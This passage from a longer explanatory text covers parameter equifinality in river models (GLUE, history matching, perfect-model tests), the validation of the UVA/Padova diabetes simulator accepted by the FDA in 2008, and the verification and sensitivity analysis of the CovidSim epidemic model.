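Here *a* is the share of the rain that does not evaporate, and *b* is the share of the remainder that reaches the river instead of sinking into deep groundwater. Suppose that 1,000 mm of rain falls in a year and the gauge records 300 mm of flow, expressed as a depth of water over the catchment. Then *a* × *b* must be 0.3, but many pairs have that product. Now suppose that loggers clear the forest and evaporation falls to 100 mm a year, so that *a* becomes 0.9 while *b* stays the same:

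| *a* before clearing | *b* | Flow before (mm) | Flow after (mm) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 300 | 450 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 300 | 540 |
| 0.3 | 1.0 | 300 | 900 |

More years of flow data from before the clearing would not help, because each year gives the same product again. A different kind of measurement would help, such as evaporation from the forest. If instruments there had recorded 400 mm, *a* would have to be 0.6, so *b* would be 0.5 and the flow after clearing would be 450 mm.

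Adding a second measurement has helped less in practice. *Beware of complexity bias* (Janssen and Yang, 2026) cites five studies that fitted models to snow cover or soil moisture as well as to flow. In all of them, predictions of flow not used in the fitting stayed about the same or got worse. The toy model suggests one reason. As long as conditions stay the same, only the product of *a* and *b* matters, and the flow data already determine it. Knowing *a* and *b* separately helps only when something changes one of them. The measured and modelled quantities may also differ despite having the same name. A model's soil moisture is typically an average over several metres of ground, while a sensor may cover a few tens of centimetres.

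Training a model several times can also fail to reveal how much well-fitting parameter sets differ. Gikalo, Reimers and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Interfering Asymmetric AdamW Updates for Constrained Exploration of Equifinality in Hybrid Models*, worked with a global model of water and carbon that combines physical equations with neural networks. Observations constrain the total water vapour leaving the land, but not how much of it passes through plants. The researchers trained ten versions of the model from different random starting points, and the plants' share varied by only 0.031 across them. They then trained ten more with a penalty for producing similar shares, using a method designed to keep the penalty from harming the fit. The spread rose to 0.491, and every new version still fitted better than the worst of the original ten. The original versions had produced similar shares because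 nothing in their training pushed them towards other values.

### Beven's case against a single best set

Keith Beven, a hydrologist at Lancaster University in England, has argued since the early 1990s that modellers should expect many parameter sets to fit equally well and stop looking for one best set. Beven (2005) explains in *A manifesto for the equifinality thesis* that the idea came partly from running models with thousands of random parameter sets and finding good fits far from the best one. Which set scores highest may change if the hydrologist uses other years of data, corrects the rainfall data or changes the scoring formula.

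Beven took the word equifinality from general systems theory and from the study of landforms, where similar hills can have quite different histories. Equifinality arises partly because modellers add parameters to represent more processes, often without collecting any new kind of data to determine them. Beven thought it would affect even a mathematically perfect model if the rainfall data contained errors, as they always do.

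Many colleagues resisted the idea that many parameter sets could fit equally well, because science is supposed to work towards one correct description and the people who commission models may see several answers as a failure. Beven pointed out that a group at the University of Arizona had independently found the same scatter of good fits, although it rejected his conclusion and kept looking for better ways to find the optimum.

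### GLUE step by step

Beven and Binley (1992), in *The future of distributed models*, had already turned the idea into a procedure, generalised likelihood uncertainty estimation, or GLUE:

1. Draw many parameter sets at random from the ranges considered possible.
2. Run the model with each set.
3. Score each run against the observed flow.
4. Reject the sets that score below a threshold.
5. Divide each remaining score by the sum of the remaining scores, so that the results add up to 1 and can serve as weights.
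6. Sort the remaining sets' predictions, add up their weights in that order, and read off a range, usually from the 5 percent point to the 95 percent point.

Hydrologists have used many scores in step 3. One of the most popular in the field is the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency:

NSE = 1 − Σ(observed − simulated)² / Σ(observed − mean observed)²

A perfect fit scores 1. A model that does only as well as predicting the average flow every day scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0.

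A small example is a model with one tank. A share *c* of the rain enters the tank, and a share *k* of the water in it drains into the river each day. The tank starts empty. Over four days, 20, 0, 10 and 0 mm of rain fall, and the river gauge records flows of 6, 3, 5 and 2 mm. With *c* = 0.6 and *k* = 0.5, 12 mm enters the tank on the first day and 6 mm drains out. On the second day 3 mm drains out, leaving 3 mm. On the third day 6 mm enters, bringing the tank to 9 mm, and 4.5 mm drains out. On the fourth day 2.25 mm drains out. The squared errors add up to 0.31, and the squared differences between the observed flows and their mean add up to 10, so the score is 1 − 0.31/10, or 0.97.

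The table gives the results for five parameter sets with a threshold of 0.7. The last two columns are predictions for a 50 mm storm that falls on an empty tank and is followed by dry weather.

| *c* | *k* | NSE | Weight | Flow on storm day (mm) | Flow four days later (mm) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.97 | 0.38 | 15 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.84 | 0.33 | 15 | 0.4 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.72 | 0.28 | 16 | 2.1 |
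| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 | rejected | | |
| 1.0 | 0.8 | −10.3 | rejected | | |

With only three parameter sets left, the range runs from the lowest prediction to the highest. For the day of the storm it is 15 to 16 mm, which is precise enough for a flood warning. Four days later it is 0.4 to 2.1 mm, a factor of five, which is too wide to help a water company decide how much it can pump in a drought.

Many parameter sets fit equally well partly because the Nash–Sutcliffe score squares the errors, so a few flood days can outweigh months of low flow. *An Adjusted Ersatz Discrepancy for Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2026) measures how strongly each HYMOD parameter influences this score. The index was 0.70 for the drainage rate of the fast tanks and 0.004 for that of the slow tank. The score therefore gives a hydrologist almost no information about the slow tank's drainage rate, which matters most in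 a drought, and running the model more times does not help.

### The dispute over informal scores

Statisticians and some hydrologists objected that scores like this are not probabilities. In formal Bayesian statistics, the weight of a parameter set depends on its likelihood, which is how probable the observed data would be if that set were correct. Likelihoods from independent batches of data multiply, so if each batch is twice as probable under set A as under set B, ten batches together are 1,024 times as probable under set A.

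Mantovan and Todini (2006), in *Hydrological forecasting uncertainty assessment*, argued that GLUE's informal scores do not allow this kind of coherent learning. The first two sets in the example scored 0.97 and 0.84, a ratio of 1.16. If the same rain, flows and errors occurred a hundred more times, the scores and their ratio would not change, so the hydrologist would learn nothing from the extra evidence. Scoring two identical batches separately and multiplying the results would raise the ratio to 1.33, while scoring them together would leave it at 1.16, so the answer would depend on how the hydrologist divided the data. *Appraisal of the Generalized Likelihood Uncertainty Estimation (GLUE) Method* says more bluntly that an arbitrary score gives arbitrary results, which have no place in scientific work.

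Beven, Smith and Freer (2008), in *So just why would a modeller choose to be incoherent?*, replied that formal Bayesian inference is a special case of GLUE, suitable when the modeller is willing to make very strong assumptions about the errors. Errors in river models can share a cause. If a rain gauge misses part of a storm, the computed flow may be too low for a week, and an analyst who counts the seven daily errors as independent pieces of evidence will be too confident. Beven and colleagues slightly changed Mantovan and Todini's hypothetical example so that the assumed errors no longer matched the real ones. Formal inference then gave well-defined but incorrect parameters. Similarly, in O'Hagan's machine example, more data made the analyst more confident in a wrong efficiency.

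In *Equifinality of formal (DREAM) and informal (GLUE) Bayesian approaches in hydrologic modeling?*, Vrugt, ter Braak and colleagues (2008) compared the two approaches on real rivers, including the Leaf River in Mississippi. For GLUE, they ran HYMOD with 100,000 parameter sets and kept the best 1 percent. Their formal method allowed errors to persist from one day to the next and gave each of the 57 storms in the calibration period its own correction to the measured rainfall.

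The two methods gave similar uncertainty ranges for the flow but very different ones for the parameters. GLUE's parameter ranges covered almost all the values the researchers had allowed at the start, while the formal method's ranges were narrow. Vrugt and colleagues ask whether equifinality might come from a weak method that attributes every error to the parameters, including errors in the rainfall data. GLUE also badly underestimated the flow in three storms during the test period, because it did not account separately for errors in the measured rain.

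The narrow ranges may still be wrong, because 57 adjustable rainfall corrections can also compensate for mistakes in the model's structure. Vrugt and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell the sources of error apart. The critics do seem right that a GLUE range has no fixed meaning, since a range labelled 90 percent may contain far more or far less than 90 percent of future flows. A formal 90 percent range can be expected to contain about 90 percent of them only if the assumptions about errors hold. For flow, a hydrologist can check either method by counting how many later observations fall inside the range. The parameters can't be checked this way because nobody can measure the Leaf River's true soil store.

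For some uses that doesn't matter, but James Kirchner, a hydrologist then at Berkeley, argued that it matters a great deal for science. *Getting the right answers for the right reasons* (Kirchner, 2006) compared models with many parameters to "mathematical marionettes" that dance to match the calibration data even if their premises are unrealistic. For example, chemical tracers show that much of the water in a small stream during a storm is often old water that the new rain has pushed out of the ground. A model that sends the new rain straight to the stream can still reproduce the flow, but it will be wrong about when a pollutant in the rain arrives. Kirchner wanted models with few parameters, which can fail to fit the data, and tests aimed at their mechanisms. The same worry applies to a language model when different mechanisms could produce the same answers.

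### Ruling out parameter sets by history matching

History matching also keeps many parameter sets, but it asks only which ones the data rule out. It uses a measure called implausibility:

implausibility = |observation − emulated output| / √(emulator variance + measurement variance + discrepancy variance)

An emulator is a fast statistical approximation to a slow model. The analyst runs the real model at hundreds of parameter sets, and the emulator estimates the output everywhere else, with a margin of error. Analysts need emulators because models with many parameters have so many combinations to try. Iskauskas and colleagues, who calibrated particle-collision models with about 20 parameters each, note that running a model at just the corners of its parameter space would take more than half a million runs.

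Suppose a gauge recorded a flood peak of 100 cubic metres per second. The standard deviation is 3 for measurement error, 4 for model discrepancy and 12 for the emulator. The variances add up to 9 + 16 + 144 = 169, so the combined standard deviation is 13. One parameter set has an emulated peak of 126, which is 26 above the recorded one, so its implausibility is 26/13 = 2. Another has an emulated peak of 165 and an implausibility of 65/13 = 5. The usual cut-off is 3, because any distribution with a single mode has at least 95 percent of its probability within three standard deviations of the mean. The analyst therefore keeps the first set and rejects the second.

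The first set may have survived only because the emulator was so uncertain. The analyst therefore runs the real model again at parameter sets drawn from the surviving region and builds a better emulator there. If the new emulator still gives 126 for the first set but with negligible error, the square root falls to 5, the implausibility rises to 5.2 and the analyst rejects that set too. These rounds, called waves, usually continue until the emulator adds little to the total uncertainty.

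When there are several observations, analysts often use the largest implausibility, as *Emulation and History Matching using the hmer Package* (2022) describes, so a parameter set has to pass on every output. A good match to floods cannot make up for a very poor match to summer flow, although it can in a single Nash–Sutcliffe score. Every parameter set may fail, which would mean that the model cannot match the data within the stated errors. GLUE can also reject every parameter set if it uses a fixed threshold, but not if the hydrologist keeps the best 1 percent whatever their scores.

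History matching depends heavily on the discrepancy variance, which the analyst must supply. If the standard deviation for discrepancy in the flood example were 25 instead of 4, both parameter sets would survive even with a perfect emulator. Iskauskas and colleagues set most of theirs to between 1 and 3 percent of each observation and admit that such a figure is hard to derive. An analyst who sets the variance too low can reject the right parameters, and one who sets it too high may reject hardly any.

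### Testing the calibration procedure on an artificial world

All these methods are meant to find the right parameters, or at least a range that contains them. Modellers can't check this on a real river, where the true parameters are unknown, but they can check it on synthetic data. The modeller chooses parameter values, runs the model with them and treats the output as field data, often after adding measurement noise. The calibration procedure receives only these synthetic observations, and the modeller compares the parameters it recovers with the chosen ones. Hydrologists have done this since at least 1971, and climate scientists call it a perfect-model experiment.

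Paul and Proistosescu (2026), in *Optimizing Objective Model Calibration Approaches using Single Column Models*, applied the test to a climate model reduced to a single column of air over the Southern Great Plains of the United States. The column keeps most of the full model's formulas for clouds, rain and aerosols, but takes little enough computing to run hundreds of times. They varied 31 parameters and used the model's default values as the truth. They ran the model with one group of 100 random parameter sets and another of 500, trained an emulator on each group, and used each emulator to try 10,000 more sets.

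The best match in each of the four collections reproduced the vertical profile of cloud almost exactly, with a typical error of 0.01 in cloud fraction, but its parameters were scattered over their allowed ranges. Two or three parameters were usually close to their true values, but they were different ones each time. Larger collections did not help, because the search settled on another wrong combination. Using longer records, or matching how the clouds changed over time as well as their average, did not help either.

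With 60 days of data, the best fits to several cloud and radiation measures had errors near zero, but their parameters had an average normalised error between 0.3 and 0.4. If 1 stands for a parameter's whole allowed range, this is about as bad as guessing, since two random numbers between 0 and 1 differ by a third on average. Nobody would have noticed this in an ordinary calibration, where the true parameter values are unknown.

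Paul and Proistosescu had more success with a Bayesian method that estimates a range of values for each parameter. For the nine parameters that most influence the output, the typical error was 0.1 to 0.2, and here the larger collection did improve the estimates. Part of the advantage comes from counting only those nine. As expected, the method could not recover parameters that hardly affect the output. More worryingly, for one parameter, the extra warmth of a rising parcel of air, it gave a narrow range far from the true value. Someone working with real data would have taken that narrow range as a sign of success.

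Searches for a hidden parameter set often match the output without finding the parameters. *A Physics--ML Multi-Fidelity Strategy for Earth System Model Parameter Optimization* (2026) describes 17 searches for one such set. Solutions within 3 percent of the best fit differed widely in their parameters.

Janssen and Yang used artificial rivers to find out why a model that fits well can predict badly. They took real weather from 401 American catchments and generated flows with HBV, a tank model with 15 parameters. They then added noise and recalibrated the model on 1,000 days of data, 8,020 times for each of three kinds of noise. In about 90 percent of cases, the fitted parameters matched the calibration data better than the true parameters did, but did worse on new data. The model's structure was exactly right in every case, so the calibration had fitted the noise.

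They attribute this to calibration, which tends to switch on parameters that act only under certain conditions. In warm places such as Texas and the California coast, the fitted temperature below which precipitation falls as snow was too high. The model could then create a little spurious snow and adjust its melting to match random errors in the flow. Penalizing the use of such parameters brought the estimates closer to the truth overall, but the share of overfitted cases hardly changed, falling at most from 88.7 to 87.4 percent.

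Testing a calibration procedure on artificial data can show that it is unreliable, but passing the test is weaker evidence that it is reliable, because the model being calibrated also produced the data. Janssen and Yang needed five runs of their search program to find the best fit to artificial data. With real river data they needed around 100, and even then could not be sure they had found it. They suspect that the model's wrong structure is partly responsible, although the real data sets also differed in size. Beven had already raised the same concern, that these tests give confidence in a procedure only if structural error does not distort the real application.

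A modeller can make the test more demanding by generating the data with a more complex model than the one being calibrated. For instance, a two-tank river model could generate the flows used to calibrate a one-tank model. O'Hagan's machine was a test of this kind, because friction affected the data but was not included in the fitted line. If O'Hagan had generated the data from the straight line itself, the fit would have recovered the true efficiency and the procedure would have looked sound.

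## Virtual diabetic patients accepted in place of animal trials

Designers of automatic insulin pumps need to know how a pump would behave in an emergency before any patient faces one, and they can't ethically cause an emergency to find out. A hydrologist, by contrast, can wait for an extreme flood to see how a model handles it.

In type 1 diabetes the immune system destroys the cells that make insulin, the hormone that moves glucose out of the blood, so patients must take insulin for life. Too little leaves their blood glucose high, which damages the eyes, kidneys and blood vessels over the years. Too much can be dangerous within the hour, because blood glucose falls and the brain, which runs on glucose, stores only a few minutes' supply. The usual target for blood glucose is 70 to 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dl). An artificial pancreas automates the dosing. A sensor under the skin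 estimates glucose, a program called the controller chooses a dose, and a pump delivers it.

Researchers sometimes lower volunteers' glucose to about 50 mg/dl, under close control and with a glucose drip running. They are not allowed to push it far below that, or to leave someone attached to a broken pump. Kovatchev, Breton and colleagues (2009), in *In Silico Preclinical Trials*, simulated a broken pump. It jammed at its top rate of 150 units an hour, and its reservoir held 300 units, about six days' insulin for the average adult in their simulation. Glucose fell from 110 to 70 mg/dl in 37.5 minutes in a virtual patient who was very sensitive to insulin, and took more than two hours in one with low sensitivity. If real patients respond the same way, designers could use these times to decide how fast an alarm must sound.

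### What the simulator computes

The simulator comes from the University of Virginia (UVA) and the University of Padova in Italy. Its central equation is a budget for the glucose in the blood:

change in glucose = liver output + glucose from food − use by brain and red blood cells − loss through kidneys − net flow into other tissues

Further equations describe how food moves through the stomach and gut, and how insulin moves from the skin into the blood. The liver releases less glucose as blood glucose rises and, after a delay, as insulin rises. Muscle and fat take up more glucose when insulin is high. The model has 26 free parameters, and the most important are the two that set how strongly insulin acts on the liver and on the other tissues. Separate models simulate the sensor's errors and the pump.

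Blood tests alone can't determine so many parameters. If glucose is rising by 2 units a minute after a meal, food may be supplying 6 while the tissues remove 4, or supplying 5 while they remove 3. This is the hydrologists' problem of two unknowns and one measurement. The Padova group solved it using additional measurements from 204 people, who ate a meal containing chemically labelled glucose while researchers infused two other labelled forms into their veins. The labels let researchers estimate separately how much glucose came from the food, how much from the liver and how much the tissues used.

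None of the 204 people had diabetes. According to Visentin (2016, *In Silico Testing of Artificial Pancreas and New Type 1 Diabetes Treatments*), such detailed data existed only for healthy people at the time. The developers fitted the model to each person, calculated the average of each parameter and how the parameters varied together, and drew new parameter sets at random from that distribution. They replaced the body's own insulin with insulin from a pump and shifted some of the averages, such as by making the liver's glucose output higher in diabetes, and insulin sensitivity higher in children and lower in adolescents. This produced 100 virtual adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children. Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues (2014, *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator*) acknowledge that the method assumes diabetic patients differ from one another as much as healthy adults do.

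### The decision of 2008

In January 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted the simulator as a substitute for animal trials of artificial-pancreas controllers. In April the agency allowed a trial in people based only on simulated tests.

Kovatchev and colleagues argued that 300 virtual patients cover more of the variation between people than the small group of animals in a trial, and that a simulation can test a controller in more extreme conditions than an animal trial can. They did not propose skipping the human trial. They wrote that simulation could rule out bad controllers, but that good results in simulation did not guarantee good results in patients.

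The article lists three checks on the virtual patients. The simulator reproduced how much the effect of an insulin dose varies among people with diabetes, as well as glucose traces from diabetic children in a clinical trial and from adults in whom researchers had moderately lowered glucose. The article doesn't report how close these matches were. Visentin, who wrote a doctoral thesis at Padova under one of the simulator's developers, later said that nobody had validated it against trial data from people with type 1 diabetes. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless Visentin considered the early checks too informal to count as validation.

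### Average glucose was right and low glucose was wrong

Visentin systematically compared virtual patients with 24 real adults who had type 1 diabetes, in Charlottesville, Padova and Montpellier. Each adult spent two 22-hour sessions in hospital and ate dinner and breakfast in each, which gave 96 glucose traces, one per meal. For each trace, Visentin gave the same meal and insulin to all 100 virtual adults and kept the one whose glucose matched best. The table compares the real patients with their best matches from the 2008 simulator and from its 2013 revision.

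| | Real patients | 2008 version | 2013 version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average glucose (mg/dl) | 156.9 | 155.9 | 157.3 |
| Time above 180 mg/dl (%) | 33.9 | 32.7 | 33.4 |
| Time below 70 mg/dl (%) | 4.0 | 2.5 | 6.2 |
| Episodes of low glucose | 37 | 19 | 32 |
| Acceptable match in the low range (%) | | 40.7 | 86.4 |

The 2008 version missed about half of the episodes of low blood sugar, which are the main danger when a machine doses insulin, so a controller tested on it could have looked safer than it was. Checking only the average would not have revealed the problem.

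These data were new in that the core of the model came from other people. But picking the best of 100 virtual patients after seeing the real trace is a lenient test. It shows that the virtual population contains somebody who behaves like the patient, but gives little evidence of whether the simulator could have predicted that patient's trace that night. This leniency makes the 2008 version's failure more convincing and weakens the evidence from the 2013 version's success. No single virtual adult could match both the dinner and the breakfast of the same person. The virtual patients also differed from their real counterparts by 67 percent on average in how many grams of carbohydrate one unit of insulin covers, although Visentin attributes part of this to real patients who were using poor doses.

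Two of the changes in the 2013 revision dealt with low glucose. Experiments had shown that insulin's effect grows when glucose is low, so the developers added a term that strengthens that effect as glucose falls below its normal level. They also added glucagon, a hormone that makes the liver release glucose when levels drop, and weakened this response in virtual patients who had had diabetes longer. The developers also lowered the virtual patients' average glucose between meals from 140 to 120 mg/dl, set their insulin doses by rules closer to clinical practice, and discarded any patient with implausible parameters.

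To check the insulin term, Dalla Man and colleagues used data from 32 patients in whom researchers had lowered glucose to 50 mg/dl. The full model had too many parameters for these data, so they fitted a much simpler one to the readings above 60 mg/dl and used it to predict the rest. The predictions were too low, as they had expected from a model without glucagon, and they took the gap to be the size of the missing glucagon response. But the gap would be the same if the new term exaggerated insulin's effect. Visentin's later finding that the 2013 version spends too much time below 70 mg/dl doesn't show which explanation is right. The jammed pump would take a patient into the range where the formula stops strengthening insulin's effect, below 60 mg/dl, and where these patients provided no data, below 50.

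### Breakfast, lunch and dinner

In both versions, the same food and insulin also produced the same curve at breakfast and at dinner, whereas a real patient's sensitivity to insulin changes during the day. Dalla Man and colleagues wrote that the FDA had accepted the simulator for a single meal only, and that results for several meals in a row "would not be realistic".

Visentin then fitted the 2013 model to 141 sessions of 23 hours from another 47 patients. The model fitted well only when food absorption and insulin sensitivity could change between meals. These patients had given only ordinary blood samples, so many combinations of parameters could produce the same fit. Visentin chose among them by favouring values close to those already in the simulator. The fitted parameters mostly agreed with the simulator's own, but this method made agreement more likely.

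The daily pattern of insulin sensitivity came from 20 patients who ate identical meals at breakfast, lunch and dinner. On average they were least sensitive at breakfast, though the difference was not statistically significant. Visentin sorted the patients into seven patterns, then randomly assigned virtual patients to those patterns in the same proportions. Two patterns came from only one patient each. The new version reproduced the spread of glucose after each meal, but it was compared with the same 20 patients used to derive the patterns.

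Visentin, Schiavon and colleagues (2018), in *The UVA/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator Goes From Single Meal to Single Day*, added the rise in glucose that many patients have before dawn and extended the simulator's stated range of use to a whole day.

In *Validation of the UVA Simulation Replay Methodology Using Clinical Data*, Villa-Tamayo, Colmegna and Breton report a stricter test of a related method from Virginia, which builds a virtual copy of a patient from that patient's own records. They used a trial in which the same people tried two kinds of automatic insulin delivery. They built each copy from one treatment, predicted the outcome of the other, and tested whether the error was too small to matter clinically. Time in the target range passed, with 84.9 percent predicted and 84.3 observed under one treatment, and 76.6 predicted and 77.4 observed under the other. An index of low-glucose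 risk also passed, but time below range failed, so low glucose was again the hardest thing to confirm. Failing an equivalence test means that the data could not show the prediction was close enough, which doesn't prove that the prediction was wrong.

### Evidence in proportion to risk

Whether these faults matter depends on how someone plans to use the simulator. Engineers can work this out with V&V 40, a standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. FDA's *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023) explains how manufacturers can apply the same approach. Mezher (2022) reported in *Computational modeling and simulation* that an earlier draft of the FDA document set out the approach in nine steps.

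The analyst first states the question of interest, which is the decision to be made, and then the context of use, which is what the simulation will contribute to the answer. The analyst then judges model influence, which is how much weight the simulation carries beside the other evidence, and decision consequence, which is how much harm a wrong decision could do. Together these determine the model risk. The higher the risk, the stronger the evidence must be that the code is correct, that the model matches reality under conditions close to the intended use, and that the analyst knows how large the errors could be.

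The simulator has had at least one fairly low-risk use. In *In Silico Head-to-Head Comparison*, Schiavon, Visentin and colleagues (2020) gave two long-acting insulins, glargine and degludec, to 100 virtual patients for 12 simulated weeks to help design a real trial. The high-risk use in the table is a hypothetical case in which a company wants to sell a new controller based on simulations, without a human trial.

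| | Planning a trial | Replacing a trial |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Question of interest | How should a trial compare the two insulins? | Can patients safely use the controller alone at home? |
| Context of use | Predict typical glucose levels under each insulin | Predict how often glucose falls dangerously low |
| Model influence | Moderate, because the real trial will decide | Very high, because there is no other evidence |
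| Consequence of an error | A wasteful or inconclusive trial | Seizures, coma or death |
| Evidence needed | A fair match to average glucose and to insulin levels in the blood | Accurate predictions of low glucose in new patients over many days, including exercise and sensor faults |

The evidence looks good enough for planning the trial. The simulator matched average glucose in earlier patients to within about 1 mg/dl. Schiavon and colleagues also checked the new insulin model. At the lower dose, it gave a peak of 16 units, compared with a measured 17. They had built the model from the same measurements, which would be a serious weakness in a high-risk use but is tolerable here. The simulation found no significant difference in the main outcome, and the real trial can show whether that is wrong. With one dosing rule, the virtual patients spent 39.5 percent of their time between 70 and 140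 mg/dl on glargine and 38.9 percent on degludec.

The same simulator falls far short of replacing the trial. Its errors are largest in the low glucose range, and *A metamodel-based flexible insulin therapy for type 1 diabetes patients* points out that it omits physical activity, which can lower glucose sharply.

Researchers most need evidence about severe lows where an error could kill, but that is also where they are least able to collect it. The framework calls for this evidence but can't supply it. Researchers can still reduce the risk of relying on the simulator, without improving it, by choosing a safer next step. In 2008 the simulation had very high influence because the FDA had no animal results for the controller, but the next step was a trial under medical supervision, where staff could step in if glucose fell too far. That supervision seems to me a better justification for the decision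 than the three early checks.

In April 2025 the FDA went further and announced a plan to phase out required animal tests for monoclonal antibodies and some other drugs, partly in favour of AI-based models of toxicity. The 2023 guidance would not cover those models, because it applies to models built from physics or biological mechanisms and excludes standalone machine learning, as MedTech Intelligence noted in *FDA Publishes Final Guidance on Assessing Credibility of CM&S in Device Submissions*. A draft guidance from January 2025 extended the ideas of context of use, model influence and decision consequence to AI models that support decisions about drugs.

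### "FDA-approved"

Kovatchev and colleagues warned in 2009 that it was premature to say the simulator had FDA approval. The agency had accepted it for certain preclinical experiments. Many later writers dropped the distinction between acceptance and approval. *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* describes the simulator as FDA-approved and credits it with "extremely high clinical relevance and reliability". Its experiments used Simglucose, an open-source reimplementation with 30 virtual patients instead of 300. *Shortcomings in the Evaluation of Blood Glucose Forecasting* correctly states that the approval concerned testing controllers, but cites it in support of a different task, predicting future glucose. It also uses an open-source version.

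The FDA accepted particular software for a particular use, and its decision doesn't validate other programs or uses. A reasonable argument for using the simulator more widely is that researchers need a common test, and 32 academic groups had used it by 2014. An error that affects two controllers equally also may not change which of them does better. This defence is weakest when the controllers differ mainly in how well they prevent low glucose, because an error in that range could easily favour one of them.

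## The CovidSim epidemic model and the deaths that were never observed

The FDA could follow simulated tests of insulin controllers with a trial under medical supervision, but the British government had no such intermediate step in March 2020. On 16 March, epidemiologists at Imperial College London predicted that covid-19 would kill about 510,000 people in Great Britain if people did nothing to stop it. A week later the country was in lockdown, so nobody will ever know how many people would have died without one.

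The prediction of 510,000 deaths appears in *Report 9* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020). It came from an agent-based model that the team had originally developed to plan for pandemic influenza, and whose published code is called CovidSim. The prediction assumed no control measures and no spontaneous changes in behaviour, which the team itself called unlikely. Testing it would have meant leaving a population unprotected, and probably uninformed, while the virus spread. Even a country whose government did nothing would not have met these conditions, because its people would have read the news and stayed away from each other. Imperial College London (2020) added a note to a paper of 2 March that described that paper's results as a reasonable worst case for planning and warned against reading them as a forecast of the most likely outcome.

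### How infection spreads between simulated people

CovidSim simulates individual people on a map. Census data determine how many live in each area, how old they are and how large their households are. The program assigns people to schools and workplaces of realistic size, using data on how far people commute. People also meet at random in the wider community, mostly near where they live. When an infected person meets someone who can still catch the virus, the chance that it spreads depends on how close and how long the contact is, and on the stage of the disease.

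Ferguson and colleagues doubled the contact rate in schools to match how often children caught influenza in past pandemics. With their settings, about a third of infections happened at home, a third in schools and workplaces, and a third in the community. They set R0, the average number of people one case infects when nobody is immune, at 2.4, based on the early growth of the epidemic in Wuhan. They assumed that 4.4 percent of infected people would go to hospital, that 30 percent of those would need critical care, and that half of the critical cases would die. Including deaths among other patients, the death rate among infected people was 0.9 percent overall, ranging from 0.002 percent for children under ten to 9.3 percent for people over eighty.

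Policies change the contact rates. Closing schools removes contacts at school, but raises contacts at home by 50 percent for the families affected and contacts in the community by 25 percent. Under home isolation, 70 percent of people with symptoms comply and cut their contacts outside the home by 75 percent for a week. The team had to assume these figures because nobody had yet seen how the British would respond to such orders in this pandemic.

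Most of this detail has little effect on the headline number. Without countermeasures, 81 percent of the simulated population caught the virus. Multiplying Britain's 65 million people by 0.81 and by the fatality ratio of 0.009 gives about 470,000 deaths, not far from the model's 510,000. The fatality ratio matters much more. The team's 95 percent range for it was 0.4 to 1.4 percent, and scaling the 510,000 in proportion gives 230,000 to 790,000 deaths. The model includes households, schools and workplaces mainly so that it can compare policies such as closing schools.

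### Verification: a messy program that gave the same answers

Criticism soon turned to the code. According to Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, the code had about 15,000 lines adapted from several decades of earlier models, and many of them lacked comments explaining what they did. The team did not release the original, but published a cleaned-up version in April 2020. One newspaper reported the verdict that the code was "a buggy mess". Horner and Symons found that the simulator did not meet the standards engineers use for software whose failure could do serious harm.

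One bug came up in Parliament. In the University of Edinburgh's *COVID‑19 Modelling & Epidemiological Analysis*, Graeme Ackland, a physicist who helped to test the program, calls it irrelevant. It concerned the random seed, a number that determines the sequence of random draws in a run. Two runs with the same seed should give identical results, and when they don't, other bugs are harder to find. But each run still simulates one possible epidemic as long as the draws remain random, and the average over many runs should hardly change.

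Stephen Eglen, a computational neuroscientist at Cambridge, then reran the analysis independently and issued a certificate, which CODECHECK (2020) published on 29 May. According to Imperial College London's *Codecheck confirms reproducibility of COVID-19 model results*, most of the numbers were within 5 percent of those in Report 9. They differed because the new code no longer varied between identical runs, used slightly different population data, and averaged ten runs where the report had used one. Eglen worked with the cleaned-up code, while a group of computational scientists in Amsterdam, London and Poznań reproduced the original program's results exactly. The group managed this on only one cloud computing service, and their attempt on a Linux machine failed.

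Rerunning a program does not fully verify it. If a programmer had typed the wrong hospitalisation rate for one age group, every rerun would repeat the error. A better check is for a second team to write its own program from the published description. The multiplication above is a crude version of this check for the headline number, and it rules out any large error there. It can't rule out large errors in the comparisons between policies, because those depend on parts of the program that the multiplication leaves out.

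Even perfect code would leave open the main question, whether the model's rules resemble Britain. Shoukat and Moghadas (2020), in *Agent-Based Modelling*, describe each run of such a model as a kind of theorem, which shows that the output follows from the rules. The University of Cambridge noted that Eglen had not reviewed the epidemiology. A reply to the critics, reported by Medical Brief, said that the conclusions about lockdown relied on no mathematical model, only on the scientific consensus that the virus was highly transmissible and killed more than 0.5 percent of the people it infected. That is a good defence of the claim that hundreds of thousands of people were at risk, but it doesn't help with the choice between closing schools and isolating the elderly.

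### Uncertainty: which inputs move the death toll

Sensitivity analysis measures how much each uncertain input contributes to the uncertainty of the output. Suppose a model computes deaths as infections multiplied by the fatality ratio. Infections may be 10 or 30 million, the ratio may be 0.5 or 1 percent, and all four combinations are equally likely. The table gives deaths in thousands.

| | Ratio 0.5% | Ratio 1% | Average |
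| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 million infected | 50 | 100 | 75 |
| 30 million infected | 150 | 300 | 225 |
| Average | 100 | 200 | 150 |

The four results differ from the overall average of 150 by −100, −50, 0 and 150, so their variance, the mean squared difference, is 8,750. To find the share due to infections alone, the analyst averages the results over the fatality ratio at each infection level, which gives 75 and 225. Each is 75 from the overall average, so their variance is 75², or 5,625, which is 64 percent of the total. Averaging over infections instead gives 100 and 200 for the two fatality ratios, with a variance of 2,500, or 29 percent of the total. The remaining 7 percent is due to an interaction, because doubling the fatality ratio adds 50,000 deaths when few people are infected but 150,000 when many are. Statisticians call the share due to a single input its first-order Sobol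 index.

These shares depend on the ranges the analyst chooses. If infections could only be 19 or 21 million, the fatality ratio would account for 98 percent of the variance instead of 29 percent.

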